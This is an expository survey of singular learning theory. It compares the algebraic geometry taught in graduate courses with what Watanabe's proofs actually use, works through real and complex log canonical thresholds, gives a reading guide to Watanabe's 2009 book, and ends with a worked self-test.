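In August 2026, Fadinger-Held and Windisch used the computer algebra system Macaulay2 on their fuel-consumption example, now with n ratios x_i/y_i and hence 2n variables. The error polynomial is singular on the diagonal, where all x_i are equal and all y_i are equal. They blow up the diagonal, factor out the square of the exceptional coordinate, and let the program check that the leftover factor defines a smooth hypersurface transversal to the exceptional one. This worked for n = 3 and n = 4. For n ≥ 5 the calculation was not feasible on a machine with 16 GB of memory. They report threshold 1 with m = 2 on the diagonal and conjecture the same for every n. (The threshold is that of the polynomial itself, so its square has λ = 1/2.)

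The threshold is right, but m = 2 holds only for n = 2. The centre has 2(n − 1) vanishing coordinates, so the Jacobian exponent is 2n − 3. The proof for n = 3 and n = 4 instead uses the exponent 1 from n = 2. With the correct exponent, the exceptional hypersurface has ratio n − 1, which is at least 2, and only the leftover factor has ratio 1, so m = 1.

A substitution settles every n without a computer. Let r_i = x_i/y_i, and write r̄ and ȳ for the averages. The polynomial equals

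−n · y₁⋯y_n · Σ (r_i − r̄)(y_i − ȳ).

For positive y_i, the product in front is a unit, and in suitable coordinates the sum is a₁b₁ + … + a_(n−1)b_(n−1). One blow-up at the origin of these coordinates gives threshold 1 for every n, with m = 2 if n = 2 and m = 1 otherwise. The conjecture is therefore false for n ≥ 3. Although this example is not a statistical model, the same difficulties arise for models that are. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables, and a program that checks transversality does not check exponents entered by hand.

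Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, also in August 2026, gave an algorithm that computes λ at the origin exactly for any two-parameter polynomial K(x,y) with rational coefficients. The algorithm draws the Newton polygon and tests each edge for cancellation. Where the cancellation is too strong, it substitutes y + bx^p for y, with b and p read off from the edge, and starts again. One substitution is enough for (x + y)² + y⁴, but the substitutions would go on forever for ((1 − x)y − x)², because its zero set is the curve y = x + x² + x³ + …. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x substitutions suffice, where d_x and d_y are the degrees in x and y. If cancellation remains at that point, its multiplicity gives λ, which is 1/2 in the second example.

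They applied this to networks that square their hidden values and use the same two-parameter weight matrix in every layer. For one such matrix and depths 1 to 5, λ is 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. A standard sampling estimator with fixed settings gave values 10% too low at depth 1 and 75% too low at depth 5. The exact calculation at depth 5 took under four minutes, but with fourth powers instead of squares, the calculation at depth 4 did not finish within an hour. The method requires a polynomial comparable to K, and it returns λ but not m. The case of optimal parameters with irrational coordinates is still open.

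Models with more parameters still require theory for each family. Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (March 2026) bounds λ at singular points of the zero set for networks with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs. If the true function is zero, the bound at the origin comes from counting weighted items. For each m such that the activation function has a nonzero m-th derivative at 0, there are M items of weight m for every monomial of degree m in N variables. One takes the lightest items first, allowing a fraction of the last one, until their total weight reaches NH or their number reaches MH. The number taken is an upper bound for 2λ.

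For the tanh network above, N = M = 1 and H = 2. The budget of 2 covers one item at price 1 and a third of an item at price 3, so λ ≤ 2/3, which is the exact value. Kurumadani finds that the bound agrees with the known learning coefficients for networks with one input. The theorem requires that the activation function be analytic and vanish at 0, and that the model contain the true distribution. If the activation is a polynomial, the true network must have no hidden units.

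With more inputs, the bound can be too high. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, where the true function is zero, the bound gives λ ≤ 2, but the true value is 3/2. The smaller value comes from points of the blow-up where the matrix of input weights has rank one, which the proof of the bound leaves out.

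## What a graduate course teaches that the proofs do not use

Polynomial ideals, which simplified K in the examples above, come early in a graduate course in algebraic geometry, and most of the course covers other topics. Robin Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry* (1977), a standard textbook, has five chapters, on varieties, schemes, cohomology, curves and surfaces, and an appendix on intersection theory. It explains blow-ups but proves embedded resolution only for curves on surfaces, so a statistician who reads the whole book to understand Hironaka's theorem will still have to take the general case on trust.

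### What the proofs contain

Watanabe's 2007 paper is a good text to compare with this syllabus because it proves its theorems at length, through eight lemmas. It uses geometry once, when it applies Hironaka's theorem to the product of K, ε − K, the analytic factor of the prior and the functions that define the boundary of W. (Including ε − K puts the edge of the region K ≤ ε into normal crossing form as well.) Lemma 4 then uses power series to divide the log density ratio by u^k. The other lemmas rely on Jensen's inequality, moment bounds for random functions, integration by parts and the inverse Mellin transform. Watanabe remarks that the main theorems, which relate training errors to generalisation errors, are "essentially proved by partial integration".

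The 2022 review gives the same argument in fewer steps. To justify the division by u^k, Watanabe cites only "the factor theorem", the fact from school algebra that a polynomial with a zero at c is divisible by x − c. Neither version uses sheaves, schemes, cohomology or the Nullstellensatz. The closest either text comes to these topics is a comment after Lemma 4 in the 2007 paper that the ideal of the true parameters is "trivial" once all singularities are normal crossings, but the proof of the lemma does not use that ideal.

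Several steps do look as if they needed more, and a reader who knows the course's vocabulary may expect its theorems to appear there.

### Zero sets, topology and rings

By Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, if a complex polynomial f vanishes wherever g₁, …, g_r all vanish, then some power of f lies in the ideal ⟨g₁, …, g_r⟩. The log density ratio vanishes wherever K does, but the theorem would show only that u^k divides some power of the ratio. The standard form requires u^k to divide the ratio itself. In the earlier example, f = wX + w⁴ and K = w⁴, so u^k is w², which divides f² but not f, and the standard form fails. Watanabe's proof instead uses the bound E[f²] ≤ cK, which controls how fast f vanishes as well as where.

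The closed sets of the Zariski topology are the zero sets of polynomials. This definition works over any field, including fields without a notion of distance. Watanabe's proofs use compact sets and neighbourhoods throughout, but always in the ordinary topology. On the real line, the Zariski-closed sets are the finite sets and the line itself. Every subset of the line is then compact, so requiring W to be compact would exclude nothing. Every nonempty open set contains all but finitely many points, so saying that the posterior concentrates in a neighbourhood of the optimal parameters would be uninformative.

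A scheme is a space with rings of functions that record multiplicities. The equations x = 0 and x² = 0 have the same solution but define different schemes. Learning theory needs this kind of information too, but Watanabe gets it more simply, by working with the function K throughout instead of replacing it with its zero set.

### Gluing

A sheaf specifies which functions exist on each open set and how functions that agree on overlaps fit together. Sheaf cohomology measures what prevents local solutions from combining into a global one. The proofs add up contributions from many charts without using either, because K(g(u)) is a composition of two functions and so is already defined on the whole manifold, and a partition of unity splits the integral into pieces that each lie in one chart. Partitions of unity are also why the higher cohomology of smooth functions on a manifold is zero.

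The factor u^k, unlike K, does not always fit together across charts. Take the two-parameter regression with K = ½(a² + b²). After the blow-up, K is the square of

t = a√((1 + v²)/2) in the chart with v = b/a,

t′ = b√((1 + s²)/2) in the chart with s = a/b.

Away from the exceptional curve, t has the sign of a and t′ has the sign of b. So t′ = t where v > 0 and t′ = −t where v < 0, and reversing the sign of t′ only exchanges the two regions. Therefore no analytic function on the whole blow-up has K as its square. Geometers describe this kind of mismatch with a line bundle, which here is twisted like a Möbius strip. Watanabe avoids the problem by dividing on each cube separately, where u^k is √K.

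Divisors are closer to what the proofs contain. A divisor is a formal sum of hypersurfaces with integer coefficients. The exponents 2k_j are the coefficients of the divisor of K(g(u)), and the exponents h_j are those of the divisor of the Jacobian. Geometers call the second divisor the relative canonical divisor and its coefficients discrepancies. Anyone who can read the tables of k and h in the section on blow-ups already knows this part. The course goes on to study when two divisors differ by the divisor of a rational function, but Watanabe does not need this for his argument.

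### Counting and classifying

On a compact complex curve, the Riemann–Roch theorem helps count the independent functions whose poles are no worse than prescribed ones. Watanabe's proofs do not use it. The poles they depend on are those of ζ(z), a function of one complex variable, and integrating powers of coordinates is enough to locate them.

Intersection theory counts the points where varieties meet, with multiplicities, but these multiplicities are different from the multiplicity m. For example, the parabolas y = x² and y = −x² touch at the origin with intersection multiplicity 2. For K = (y² − x⁴)², the exceptional curve of the second blow-up has k = 4 and h = 2, so λ = 3/8. No other hypersurface attains this value, so m = 1. Finding m requires knowing which hypersurfaces meet in a chart, but not how often or how closely the original curves meet.

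A moduli space has one point for each equivalence class of objects of a given type. Watanabe integrates over W itself, where the prior is well behaved, even though many parameters give the same density. Identifying those parameters would move the difficulty from K to the prior. For Y = abX + noise with true value ab = 0, the only remaining parameter would be c = ab, and K = ½c² would look regular, with m = 1. But a uniform prior on the square [−1,1]² would become the density ½ log(1/|c|) on [−1,1], which is infinite at c = 0, and the logarithm would make m = 2 again.

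### The syllabus sorted

| Topic | Grade | What Watanabe's proofs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic functions, manifolds, proper maps | used in the proofs | power series, charts, compactness |
| Statement of Hironaka's theorem | used in the proofs | the map g and the exponents k, h |
| Projective space and blow-ups | useful for computing examples | only the existence of g |
| Ideals and Hilbert's basis theorem | useful for computing examples | the function K |
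| Divisors | useful for computing examples | exponents listed chart by chart |
| Nullstellensatz | not used | the bound E[f²] ≤ cK |
| Zariski topology | not used | ordinary distance |
| Schemes | not used | the function K |
| Sheaves and their cohomology | not used | charts and a partition of unity |
| Line bundles | not used | division on each cube |
| Riemann–Roch | not used | integrals of powers |
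| Intersection theory | not used | a count of minimal coordinates |
| Moduli | not used | an integral over W |

For the middle grade, Aoyagi's (2008) *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* shows how much algebra serious examples require. It covers neural networks with one hidden layer and mixtures of normal distributions. Aoyagi uses the ascending chain condition, a form of Hilbert's basis theorem, to reduce each model's infinitely many polynomials to finitely many. The rest of the calculation uses changes of generators, repeated blow-ups and monomial changes of variables.

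For a tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden units, where the true function is zero, Aoyagi's formula near the origin reduces to

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the largest integer with i² ≤ H. For H = 2 this gives 2/3, as the calculation with ideals did. For H = 100 it gives 5, while d/2 is 100. The word "subscheme" appears in Aoyagi's definition of the threshold, but in the theorems the subscheme is just a point or the zero set of K.

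### Real parameters and complex geometry

Hartshorne's first chapter assumes an algebraically closed field, where every non-constant polynomial in one variable has a root. The complex numbers are such a field, but the real numbers are not. Aoyagi observes that geometers usually study thresholds under the same assumption, whereas the parameters of a statistical model are real. Several theorems from the course are false as stated over the real numbers.

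A graduate course teaches the Nullstellensatz, by which, over the complex numbers, any polynomial that vanishes on the zeros of an ideal has a power in that ideal. This fails over the reals. The only real zero of x² + y² is the origin, where x also vanishes, but no power of x is a multiple of x² + y². If x^N = (x² + y²)h(x,y) for some polynomial h, then setting x = i and y = 1 would give i^N = 0, which is false. *Real Algebraic Geometry* (Plaumann, 2023) treats the real version as a separate topic. In the real version, f vanishes on the real zeros of an ideal exactly when some even power of f plus a sum of squares lies in the ideal. For f = x, x² + y² is such an expression.

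Dimension also behaves differently over the reals. Over the complex numbers, the zero set of one non-constant polynomial in d variables always has dimension d − 1. Over the reals it can be smaller, because the single equation f₁² + … + f_r² = 0 holds only where every f_i is zero. This is how the single function K can vanish at just one point of a space with many dimensions.

The thresholds differ for the same reason. Over the complex numbers, x² + y² is the product of the coordinates x + iy and x − iy, as noted earlier. Its zero set is a pair of crossing lines, with threshold 1 and multiplicity 2. Over the reals, the zero set is a point, and the usual blow-up gives threshold 1 again but multiplicity 1. The volumes confirm this. In the real plane, the region x² + y² < ε has area πε, without a logarithm. In complex coordinates u = x + iy and v = x − iy, the region |uv| < ε with |u| and |v|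 at most 1 has volume

π²ε²(1 + 2 log(1/ε)).

The power is ε² rather than ε because each complex coordinate has two real dimensions. Complex geometers compensate by integrating |f|^(−2s) instead of the |f|^(−s) used in the real theory.

For x² + y² + z², the real and complex thresholds differ. Blowing up the origin gives an exceptional surface with ratio 3/2 and leaves the factor 1 + y² + z². This factor has no real zeros, but its complex zeros form a smooth surface with ratio 1. The real threshold is therefore 3/2, while the complex threshold is 1.

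Saito's *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007), a note written to answer questions from Watanabe, generalizes this comparison. A resolution with real centres extends to the complex numbers. The complex threshold is then the minimum of the ratios over all hypersurfaces, and the real threshold is the minimum over those that contain real points, so the real threshold is never smaller than the complex one. The complex threshold is at most 1, because the strict transform of the zero set always has complex points and its ratio is at most 1. The real threshold can exceed 1, but only if the real zero set has codimension at least 2.

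Saito also gives a formula for many isolated zeros. If the lowest-degree part of f has degree r and no real zero except the origin, one blow-up resolves f, and the real threshold is d/r, where d is the number of variables. For a sum of d squares, this is d/2. Using the complex threshold for a regular model with ten parameters would therefore give 1 instead of 5 as the coefficient of log n.

The two thresholds can differ even when both are below 1. Take

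f = (x² + y² + z²)² + x⁶ + y⁶ + z⁶.

The formula gives a real threshold of 3/4. Over the complex numbers, the first blow-up leaves a curve where normal crossing fails, and a blow-up along that curve adds the ratio 4/6, so the complex threshold is at most 2/3. A statistician can ignore the curve because it has no real points.

Saito's results also explain why the b-function of x₁² + … + x_d² had the roots −1 and −d/2. The largest root is always the negative of the complex threshold, and the negative of the real threshold is also a root.

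For some families, the complex literature gives the correct real threshold. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) studies products of real linear functions, whose zero sets are unions of hyperplanes. A known resolution for the complex case blows up the intersections of these hyperplanes, starting with the smallest. All the centres are real linear subspaces, so every hypersurface in the resolution has real points, and the real and complex thresholds are equal. By the addition rule for exponents, an intersection of codimension r that lies in hyperplanes with total exponent N contributes the ratio r/N. For xyz(x + y + z), the origin gives 3/4, each line where two planes meet gives 2/2, and each plane gives 1. The threshold is therefore 3/4, and K = (xyz(x + y + z))² has λ = 3/8.

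Kosta and Windisch need schemes and the Nullstellensatz to move between the two fields. They define a real point of a scheme X as a morphism from Spec(ℝ) to X, then show that in an affine chart this is a point with real coordinates. Watanabe's proofs start with real coordinates, so they don't need this translation. Hironaka's theorem applies directly to real analytic functions, as *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) also notes before using it on K and a quantum counterpart of K simultaneously.

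### Where the omitted subjects return

Proofs of Hironaka's theorem use ideal sheaves, which assign an ideal to each open set in a compatible way. These sheaves are the natural way to show that the local choices described earlier lead to the same centre wherever two regions overlap.

As Fadinger-Held and Windisch explain, complex thresholds are also important in the minimal model programme, which aims to classify algebraic varieties by simplifying them step by step. The threshold of a hypersurface measures how large a multiple of it one can take before the singularities become so bad that minimal models are no longer expected to exist. Some of the steps are surgeries called flips, and it is still not known whether every sequence of flips must end. Vyacheslav Shokurov conjectured that the set of complex thresholds in each dimension contains no infinite increasing sequence. This is now a theorem,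 and it gives a partial proof by induction that flips terminate. Watanabe's reviews refer to work of this kind when they mention that the log canonical threshold is important in higher-dimensional geometry, but the statistical proofs use none of it.

*On the divisorial geometry of volume asymptotics of sublevel sets* (Grulha, June 2026) is an example of current research on thresholds. It studies which ratios can be recovered from the volume of the region |f| < ε for a complex function f. An unnecessary blow-up can add a ratio that is not a pole of the zeta function, as an earlier example showed. Grulha calls the actual poles the visible spectrum and proves that the volume expansion determines them one after another, together with their orders and coefficients.

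The paper also describes the ratios through arcs, which are curves given by power series in a variable t. For example, on the cusp f = x² − y³, we can look at arcs where x starts with t³ and y with t². Five coefficients must then be zero, three of x and two of y, and f usually vanishes to order 6. The quotient 5/6 is the ratio of the last exceptional curve and also the threshold of f.

Integrating |f|^(−s) in place of |f|^(−2s) doubles the complex threshold; Grulha's paper incorrectly says that it would halve it. For f = z in one complex variable, |z|^(−2s) is integrable near 0 for s < 1, and |z|^(−s) is integrable for s < 2.

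In November, *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* took up the real case with schemes over ℝ, ideal sheaves and motivic zeta functions, whose coefficients are classes of varieties instead of numbers. One of its results needs much less background to use. An n-jet is an arc cut off after the term t^n. If Y_n is the set of real n-jets that satisfy f = 0 up to order t^n, then the real threshold of f is

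d − the largest value of (dimension of Y_n)/(n + 1) over all n.

For x² + y² + z², n = 1 is enough. A 1-jet consists of a point and a velocity. Over the reals, the point must be the origin and the velocity is free, so the dimension is 3 and the threshold is 3 − 3/2 = 3/2. Over the complex numbers, the point can move on a two-dimensional cone, and at a typical point the velocity has two free dimensions, so the dimension is 4 and the threshold is 3 − 4/2 = 1.

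Each author has different letters for the same exponents. The table shows the notation for one hypersurface.

| Source | Exponent of the function | Exponent of the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe | 2k | h | (h + 1)/(2k) |
| Saito | m | a | (a + 1)/m |
| Grulha | m | k | (k + 1)/m |
| *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* | N | ν − 1 | ν/N |

Grulha's k is Watanabe's h, and the letter m in Saito and Grulha has nothing to do with the multiplicity m.

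The November paper also states that two standard properties of complex thresholds fail over the reals. One is lower semicontinuity, meaning that a small change in a function cannot make its threshold drop suddenly. It fails, for example, in the model where the data are normal with variance 1 and mean x² + y² + z². If the true mean is 0, then K = ½(x² + y² + z²)² and λ = 3/4. If the true mean is any μ > 0, however small, K vanishes on a sphere and λ = 1/2. The complex threshold of K is 1/2 in both cases.

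The other property is inversion of adjunction, which implies that restricting a complex function to a hyperplane never raises its threshold. Adding a fourth parameter w to the same model makes the mean x² + y² + z² + w. If the true mean is 0, the zero set is a smooth hypersurface and λ = 1/2. Restricting this real function to the hyperplane w = 0 raises λ to 3/4.

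## Reading Watanabe's 2009 book chapter by chapter

The geometry in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* fills chapters 2 and 3, pages 48 to 104, and the main theorems begin on page 158. To follow their proofs, a reader needs most of chapter 2 but can leave chapter 3 until they have a particular model to resolve.

### The eight chapters

| Chapter | Main content | Geometry involved | First reading |
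|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction (1–47) | statistical setting, statement of the four main formulas | Hironaka's theorem, as a preview | read; skim the probability section |
| 2. Singularity theory (48–76) | analytic functions, Hironaka's theorem, manifolds | this is the geometry the proofs use | read; skim algebraic sets and singular points |
| 3. Algebraic geometry (77–104) | ideals, real algebraic sets, projective space, blow-ups | tools for computing examples | postpone |
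| 4. Zeta function and singular integral (105–132) | how integrals of exp(−nK) shrink | normal crossing form of K | read; postpone the b-function |
| 5. Empirical processes (133–157) | convergence of random functions to Gaussian processes | none beyond compact sets | read the statements; postpone the last section |
| 6. Singular learning theory (158–216) | proofs of the four main formulas | the map g and the exponents k, h | read 6.1 and 6.2 closely, then 6.3; postpone 6.4 |
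| 7. Singular learning machines (217–248) | learning coefficients of networks, mixtures and Markov models | blow-ups and ideals | postpone; read together with chapter 3 |
| 8. Singular statistics (249–276) | information criteria, hypothesis tests | nothing new | skim |

The book's four main formulas are the standard form, the expansion of the free energy, the relations between training and generalisation errors for Bayesian methods, and the corresponding relations for maximum likelihood. Chapters 3, 7 and 8 make up 88 of the 276 pages, and a reader can leave them for later.

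The last section of chapter 5 can wait because it concerns the fluctuation of Gaussian processes. In the 2022 review, Watanabe integrates by parts over such a process to find the generalisation loss, but not to find the free energy.

Section 6.4 can wait because maximum likelihood raises a separate difficulty. *Overview of Singular Learning Theory* points out that minimising Kₙ and then averaging over samples gives a different result from averaging first. In the earlier two-parameter regression, the minimum of Kₙ averages about −1/n, while the minimum of K is 0. The free energy is an integral over all parameters, so the proof for it doesn't require finding a minimum of Kₙ.

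*Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* is a useful companion, with one section for each chapter of the book. Its example needs some caution because the log density ratio of Gaussian mixtures can fail the analyticity condition in section 6.1. The last section of chapter 7 is essential for these models.

### What sections 6.1 and 6.2 depend on

Section 6.1 proves the standard form, and section 6.2 uses it to expand the free energy.

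| Section | Step | Earlier result | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | K and the volume factor become monomials | Hironaka's theorem | 2.4, 2.5 |
| 6.1 | the integral becomes a finite sum over charts | compactness, partitions of unity | 2.6 |
| 6.1 | u^k divides the log density ratio | function-valued power series | 5.2 |
| 6.1 | ξₙ converges to a Gaussian process | central limit theorem for random functions | 5.1, 5.3 |
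| 6.2 | nKₙ becomes nu^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u) | standard form | 6.1 |
| 6.2 | each integral shrinks like a power of n times a power of log n | state density function, Mellin transform | 4.1–4.4 |
| 6.2 | the random remainder converges in distribution | continuous functions preserve convergence in distribution | 5.1 |
| 6.2 | the average of the remainder converges too | moment bounds on the largest value of \|ξₙ\| | chapter 5 |

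The table omits Chapter 3. Watanabe's 2021 lectures at the Tokyo Institute of Technology follow nearly the same order as the steps above. Of the 15 lectures, 4 and 5 cover algebraic geometry and resolution, 6 to 9 cover the zeta function and the integrals, 10 covers empirical processes, and 11 covers the free energy.

### Two routes

The shorter route starts with Watanabe's 2022 review, which goes from Hironaka's theorem to the standard form in a few pages and reaches the free energy soon afterwards. A reader can see the whole argument in one sitting, but the review omits most of the proofs. Watanabe refers to the book for the continuation of the zeta function, the inverse Mellin transform and the convergence of the moments of ξₙ, and asserts without proof that the variance condition holds whenever the model contains the truth.

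The review also has small errors that can slow a careful reader. The formula that divides the integrand of the marginal likelihood by the likelihood at w₀ is missing the prior φ on its right-hand side, though φ appears there later, in the derivation of the posterior. The second of the review's two formulas for WAIC, Watanabe's estimate of the generalisation loss, wrongly takes the logarithm of the posterior variance.

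The other route is to read the book in order. According to its preface, "No specialized mathematical knowledge is necessary to read this book", because each chapter introduces the mathematics it needs. This suits readers who find summaries hard to follow. *Singular learning theory comprehensive 1*, for example, criticizes short online introductions as confusing because they skip concepts, and works from Watanabe's textbooks instead. The disadvantage is that ideals and projective space come long before any proof about learning, and a reader may give up in chapter 3 without having needed that material.

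A reader who mainly wants the proofs will do better to read the review first and then use the dependency table to look up each proof it omits. Reading the book in order is better for someone who has never studied convergence of random functions, or who intends to compute learning coefficients and will need chapter 3 anyway.

Some courses include more geometry. *Singular learning theory 2026* (Windisch, 2026) outlines lectures at KU Leuven, with a session on schemes and coherent sheaves of ideals before resolution and two later sessions on the proof of the free energy formula. The session on schemes prepares students for research on resolutions and thresholds, but Watanabe's proof does not require it.

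### Where readers get stuck

**An integral that should be finite is infinite.** David Kewei Lin started from a slide that gave the asymptotic formula for integrals over all non-negative coordinates, tried exp(−nxy), and found that the integral diverges. The formula needs a compact domain. On a square of side M the integral is

(log n + 2 log M + 0.577…)/n,

with an exponentially small error. For fixed M, the size of the square affects only the constant next to log n. If M goes to infinity first, there is no finite answer. In the book, the compactness of W and the properness of g rule this out.

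**The order of integration seems to matter.** Lin also tried the integral of z·exp(−nxyz) over the unit cube. Rescaling x and y gives the correct rate, (log n)/n. Rescaling z instead leaves a negative power of xy, whose integral diverges. Starting with the coordinates that attain λ avoids this problem. Each remaining coordinate then appears to the power h_j − 2λk_j, which is greater than −1 because (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) is greater than λ, so the remaining integral converges.

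**The cubes run from 0 to 1, not from −1 to 1.** *A short derivation of Watanabe's free energy formula* says the reason is unclear, and a commenter answered that the powers in K are even. The other half of the reason is that the volume factor contains |u^h|, where the absolute value matters if h is odd. With K = u² and h = 1, the integral of exp(−nu²)|u| from −1 to 1 is close to 1/n, but without the absolute value the two halves cancel and the result is 0.

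The same derivation replaces Kₙ with K at the start, so ξₙ never appears and resolution is not used a second time. According to a footnote in a problem set on *singular learning theory*, knowing the average loss at each fixed parameter is not enough for statements about many parameters at once, and establishing those is "highly nontrivial". The missing fact is that u^k divides the log density ratio, which is the main step of section 6.1.

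**The multiplicity comes out too large.** Simon Pepin Lehalleur's 2024 slides on *singular learning theory* give λ = 1/3 and m = 3 for x²y²(x + y)². The earlier blow-up of this function gave m = 1, because m counts coordinates in a single chart, not the three lines that meet at the origin. *Overview of Singular Learning Theory* could lead to the same error because it defines the multiplicity as the number of times the minimum occurs, without restricting the count to one chart.

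The slides also treat the case where the zero set is smooth and K grows quadratically in every direction away from it. They give λ as half the dimension of the zero set, but it should be half the codimension. For K = a² in three-dimensional space, the zero set is a plane, so λ is 1/2, but the slides' formula gives 1.

**λ jumps when the truth changes slightly.** In one exercise from the problem set, the data are normal with variance 1 and mean w³. If the true w is 0, then K = ½w⁶ and λ = 1/6. For any other true value, λ = 1/2. λ can jump like this because it describes the limit of large n with the truth held fixed. If the true w is 0.1, the true mean is 0.001. The parameters with K ≤ 1/n have means within √(2/n) of the true mean, a range that includes 0 until n reaches two million. Below that sample size, the model behaves much as if the true w were 0.

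### A self-test

Find λ and m near the origin in (a) to (d). The prior is positive except in (d).

- (a) K = a²b⁴
- (b) K = (ab + c)²
- (c) K = a² + b⁴
- (d) K = a²b², with a prior proportional to |a| near 0
- (e) Which lines of the free energy proof, written out below, use resolution?

For (a), K is already a monomial with k = (1,2) and h = (0,0). The ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. These values agree with the area of the part of the unit square where K < ε, which is 2ε^(1/4) − √ε and contains no logarithm.

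For (b), the change of coordinates from (a, b, c) to (a, b, s), with s = ab + c, has Jacobian 1 and gives K = s², so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

For (c), the two blow-ups are the same as for x² + 8y⁴ earlier. The second exceptional curve has k = 2 and h = 2, so its ratio is 3/4. All other ratios are 1, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. The sum rule gives the same values.

For (d), the prior changes h to (1,0). The ratios are 1 for a and 1/2 for b, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With a flat prior, both ratios are 1/2 and m = 2. On [−1,1]² with density |a|/2, the prior probability of the region K < ε is 2√ε − ε, or about 0.02 at ε = 10⁻⁴, compared with 0.056 for a flat prior.

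| Question | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | λ = 3/4 | adding ratios, which is the rule for a² + b⁴ |
| (a) | λ = 1/2 or 1/8 | a factor of two: the exponents of K are 2k, not k |
| (a) | m = 2 | counting every coordinate in K, not only those that attain λ |
| (b) | λ = 3/2 | using d/2 although the Hessian is not invertible |
| (b) | λ = 1 | replacing K by a²b² + c², so that ab and c can no longer cancel |
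| (c) | λ = 1 | stopping after the first blow-up |
| (c) | λ = 1/2 | forgetting the first Jacobian in the second blow-up |
| (c) | λ = 1/4 | leaving out the Jacobian altogether, or using the rule for products |
| (c) | m = 2 | counting one exceptional curve twice because it appears in two charts |
| (d) | m = 2 | resolving K without the prior |
| (d) | λ = 1 | taking the larger ratio instead of the smaller |

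Readers can catch some of these mistakes with a bound from the problem set. If the Hessian of K has rank r at an optimal parameter, λ near that point is at least r/2. Together with the earlier upper bound (r + d)/4, this means the answer to (c) is between 1/2 and 3/4, which rules out 1 and 1/4.

Question (d) also tests the problem set's claim that λ does not depend on the prior as long as the prior is supported at the true parameter. The claim is correct if "supported" means that the density is positive there. With a density proportional to |ab|, every optimal parameter is in the support in the usual mathematical sense, but the density is zero at all of them and λ rises to 1.

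Here is the review's proof of (e), in the notation used so far. The sums run over the cubes, and t stands for nu^(2k).

1. Zₙ / ∏ p(Xᵢ|w₀) = ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw
2. = Σ ∫ exp(−nu^(2k) + √n u^k ξₙ(u)) b(u) u^h du
3. = Σ ∫∫ δ(t − nu^(2k)) exp(−t + √t ξₙ(u)) b(u) u^h du dt
4. ≈ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) Σ ∫∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξₙ(u)) du* dt
5. Taking −log gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a random term that converges in distribution.

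In line 4, du* is a measure on the part of the cube where the m coordinates that attain λ are zero.

Only line 2 applies Hironaka's theorem directly. The theorem turns K into u^(2k) and the volume factor into b(u)u^h, and properness makes the sum finite. Line 2 also divides the log density ratio by u^k, without which ξₙ(u) would be undefined on the zero set. Line 4 uses the exponents from line 2 in the zeta function calculation. The other lines use no geometry.

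Someone who marks line 2 only because of the monomial u^(2k) has missed the division. The division matters in line 4 because du* gives weight only to points where K = 0, and the original formula for ξₙ was 0/0 at those points. Marking line 3 or line 5 is a mistake, because line 3 is a change of variable that needs no geometry and line 5 uses a limit theorem from chapter 5 rather than Hironaka's theorem.
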